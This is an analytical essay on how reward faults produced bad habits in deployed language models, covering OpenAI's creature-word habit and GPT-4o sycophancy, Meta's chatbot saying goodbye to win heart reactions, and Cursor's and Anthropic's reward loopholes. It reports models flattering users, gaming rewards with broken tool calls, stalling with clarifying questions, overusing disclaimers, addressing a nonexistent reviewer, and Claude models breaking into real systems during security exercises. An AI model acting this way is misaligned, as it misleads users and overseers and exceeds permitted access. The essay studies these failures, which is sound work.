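OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in production fell. The drop shows how much the personality contributed to the count, but it doesn't test the reward's effect, because withdrawing a prompt leaves the trained model unchanged. For later training, the company removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. Making both changes together was sensible engineering, but it prevents anyone from working out how much each one helped. OpenAI has not published a retraining that changed the reward alone.

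OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training began before the investigators found the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words. The investigators also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were overused in the same way, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

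OpenAI links the spread to a feedback loop. A reward for playfulness makes creature metaphors more common, developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them becomes even more likely to use such metaphors. If this is right, deleting the reward would not have been enough to fix GPT-5.5. But finding creature words in the data doesn't show how much of the increase they caused. In Codex, OpenAI's immediate response was to instruct the model to avoid mentioning the creatures, which suppresses the tendency without removing it.

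*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that tests the reward alone. It studies how a judge model's trait, such as preferring one animal to another, can pass to a policy through the judge's scores. When the experimenters removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges, the transfer disappeared in both settings, although the policy still learned the required format. The removed part made up only a few percent of the reward's variance, so a small component of a reward can be responsible for a trait.

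### Which cause fits the goblins

Reward exploitation fits best, since the creature words were associated with higher scores and their overuse annoyed people. But a goblin in a Nerdy answer is arguably what the designers asked for. The problem was repetition across many answers, which a reward that scores each answer separately can't penalise, so the fault is also an omission in the reward.

The spread to ordinary prompts looks like distribution shift, because the habit appeared outside the condition that OpenAI rewarded. But it appeared there during training, so a change between training and use can't be the whole explanation. The published account doesn't involve evaluation leakage. Supervised fine-tuning is the hardest to fit under these labels, because it can pass on the habit without any reward. In Brown and Young's mazes, earlier goals persisted through a second stage of training, while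 in the goblin case an earlier reward may have affected a later model through the data it helped produce.

There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured the words and that the habit grew during training. The evidence on how the habit reached ordinary answers is weaker, and the available evidence does not establish how much of GPT-5.5's increase came from reused data.

### An update that users preferred

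In OpenAI's earlier case, an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called it "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

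In its fuller account, OpenAI said the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The company believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback was "likely amplifying the shift". It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

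This could be an interaction between reward terms that single ablations would miss. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so one change by itself could have made the model more sycophantic while improving every score the company was tracking. Retraining with each change alone and in combination, then measuring sycophancy, would settle the question, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

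The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests, which assign users to different versions of a model, seemed to like it. But these tests measure thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Thumbs ratings were also part of the reward, so the A/B result was not independent of the reward. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews earlier research in which answers that matched a user's stated view often earned higher preference ratings. A model could therefore do well in such a test because it is sycophantic.

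Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, cites four employees as saying that users were more likely to return daily to the version later released, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released HH anyway and later called the decision wrong.

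Hill and Valentino-DeVries are also more definite about the cause. They report that teams examining the ingredients of HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's account but adds no experimental evidence. The rollback doesn't isolate the cause either, because it reversed every change at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so the new ingredients in HH can't explain all of the problem.

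Exploitation is the closest label, as it was for the goblins, if the thumbs signal had the effect OpenAI suspects. Omission also played a part, since the signal didn't separate useful agreement from flattery. The A/B tests had the same weakness as a benchmark marked by the training judge, which the previous section classed as a form of evaluation leakage. None of this required a change in conditions between training and use, although long conversations or stored memories could have made the behaviour worse.

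Outside critics focused on OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some AI experts found this astounding, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavioural problems block a launch, and give more weight to expert testers even when A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and fuller release notes. In its first post, it had promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in feedback. OpenAI didn't commit to dropping the thumbs signal in either post, so most of the remedies would help it catch a similar failure but not necessarily prevent one.

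### Meta's goodbye problem

A report from Meta has the comparison group that both OpenAI cases lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that only about 0.1 percent of messages receive. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing the weight on the Love reward while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

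| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with weight 0 | – | −4% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user had typed only gibberish or "ok". People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. This suggests that the reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, which led the policy to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving.

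This is a clear case of exploitation, and the evidence that the Love reward caused it is much stronger than in either OpenAI case. Farewells became more common at each increase in weight, and the training data provides a mechanism. But Han and colleagues describe only one model at each weight, so the comparison doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. They also paired each reward with its own set of prompts, so adding the Love reward probably added training on different prompts too. This is less of a problem for the comparison between weights of 0.1 and 0.3.

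Han and colleagues found visible exploitation only at the highest weight. But more than half of the rise in the use of "bye" occurred at a weight of 0.1, and both versions trained with the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without it. The policy trained at 0.1 seems to have learned the same tendency to close conversations, but without the extreme repetition that makes it easy to notice.

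The farewells explain little of the increase in Love reactions. If messages containing "bye" remained twice as likely to get a Love reaction, the additional 2.1 percent of messages would raise Love reactions by only about 2 percent, compared with the 28 percent observed. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change in personality to a more cheerful tone. Whether that tone is an improvement or another exploit depends on what Meta wanted from the chatbot, which can't be inferred from the reaction rate.

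The main check on the reward model also could not detect a policy that earns hearts by saying goodbye, because it compares predicted hearts with actual hearts. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live reaction rate, but those models had not been trained directly on the Love reward. Han and colleagues suggest giving credit for Love only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they left this for later work and relied on choosing a moderate weight.

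### Loopholes at Cursor and Anthropic

Sometimes the fault can be found by reading the reward rules. Cursor, a company that makes a coding editor, trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company used to discard any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

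Under a simplified reward, success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a broken call earns 0. An honest attempt with a 20 percent chance of success then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is less than a broken call earns. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write, and Cursor changed that part of the reward too. These explanations are convincing, but Cursor published no comparison with a model trained on the old reward for the same period.

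Jackson and colleagues argue that exploitation is less likely to succeed when real users provide the feedback. That may be true of coding, where people notice if the work isn't done. The GPT-4o and Meta cases suggest that it is less true of conversation, where users themselves may reward the exploit.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the Mythos Preview model gamed a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, having learned to do so in tasks whose prompts did. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Resuming from a checkpoint that predates the behavior avoids having to train it away, but because Anthropic also changed the environments, the restart doesn't isolate the reward responsible.

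### What company reports can't show

Comparing a model's behaviour before and after a repair gives weak evidence of what the repair did, because companies usually change several things between versions. Anthropic ran something closer to a controlled test after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. It was looking for the origin of "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its next action. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through the training of Mythos 5, one of the models involved, and trained a copy with more environments that rewarded respecting boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 in the copy and 4.1 in the released model.

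This is evidence that the extra environments help, but a remedy can work without revealing the cause. The released model's training also included a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. If the copy wasn't trained with that penalty, the environments may not explain the whole difference. Milder biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on, which is evidence that the reward did not directly encourage it. Anthropic concluded that it had not found a single root cause.

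Few companies publish investigations that fail to find a cause. They choose which incidents to write about, and it is easier to publish an explanation of why a model kept mentioning goblins than an unexplained case of deception. Sycophancy in GPT-4o was too conspicuous to ignore. Published reports therefore can't show how often reward faults cause failures in deployed models, or how often investigations find the cause. They probably also over-represent odd words and flattery, which users can see, and under-represent faults that leave an answer looking normal.

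Outsiders usually can't check the published cases either. OpenAI gave no absolute rates or confidence intervals for the goblins and, as Bogdanovici points out, didn't separate the effects of the prompt, the reward and the reused data. Meta published the correlation for its reward model but redacted the underlying numbers. When researchers release their code, others can find mistakes the original team missed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examined an academic study of training on human feedback and found what it calls major bugs. After correcting them in one experiment, it found no evidence there for the study's claim.

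Companies can allow some checking without publishing private conversations or training data. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. Transcripts can help METR judge what the models did and whether Anthropic described it fairly. To test a claim about a particular reward, an outside investigator would also need the training checkpoints and enough computing power to rerun the comparison.
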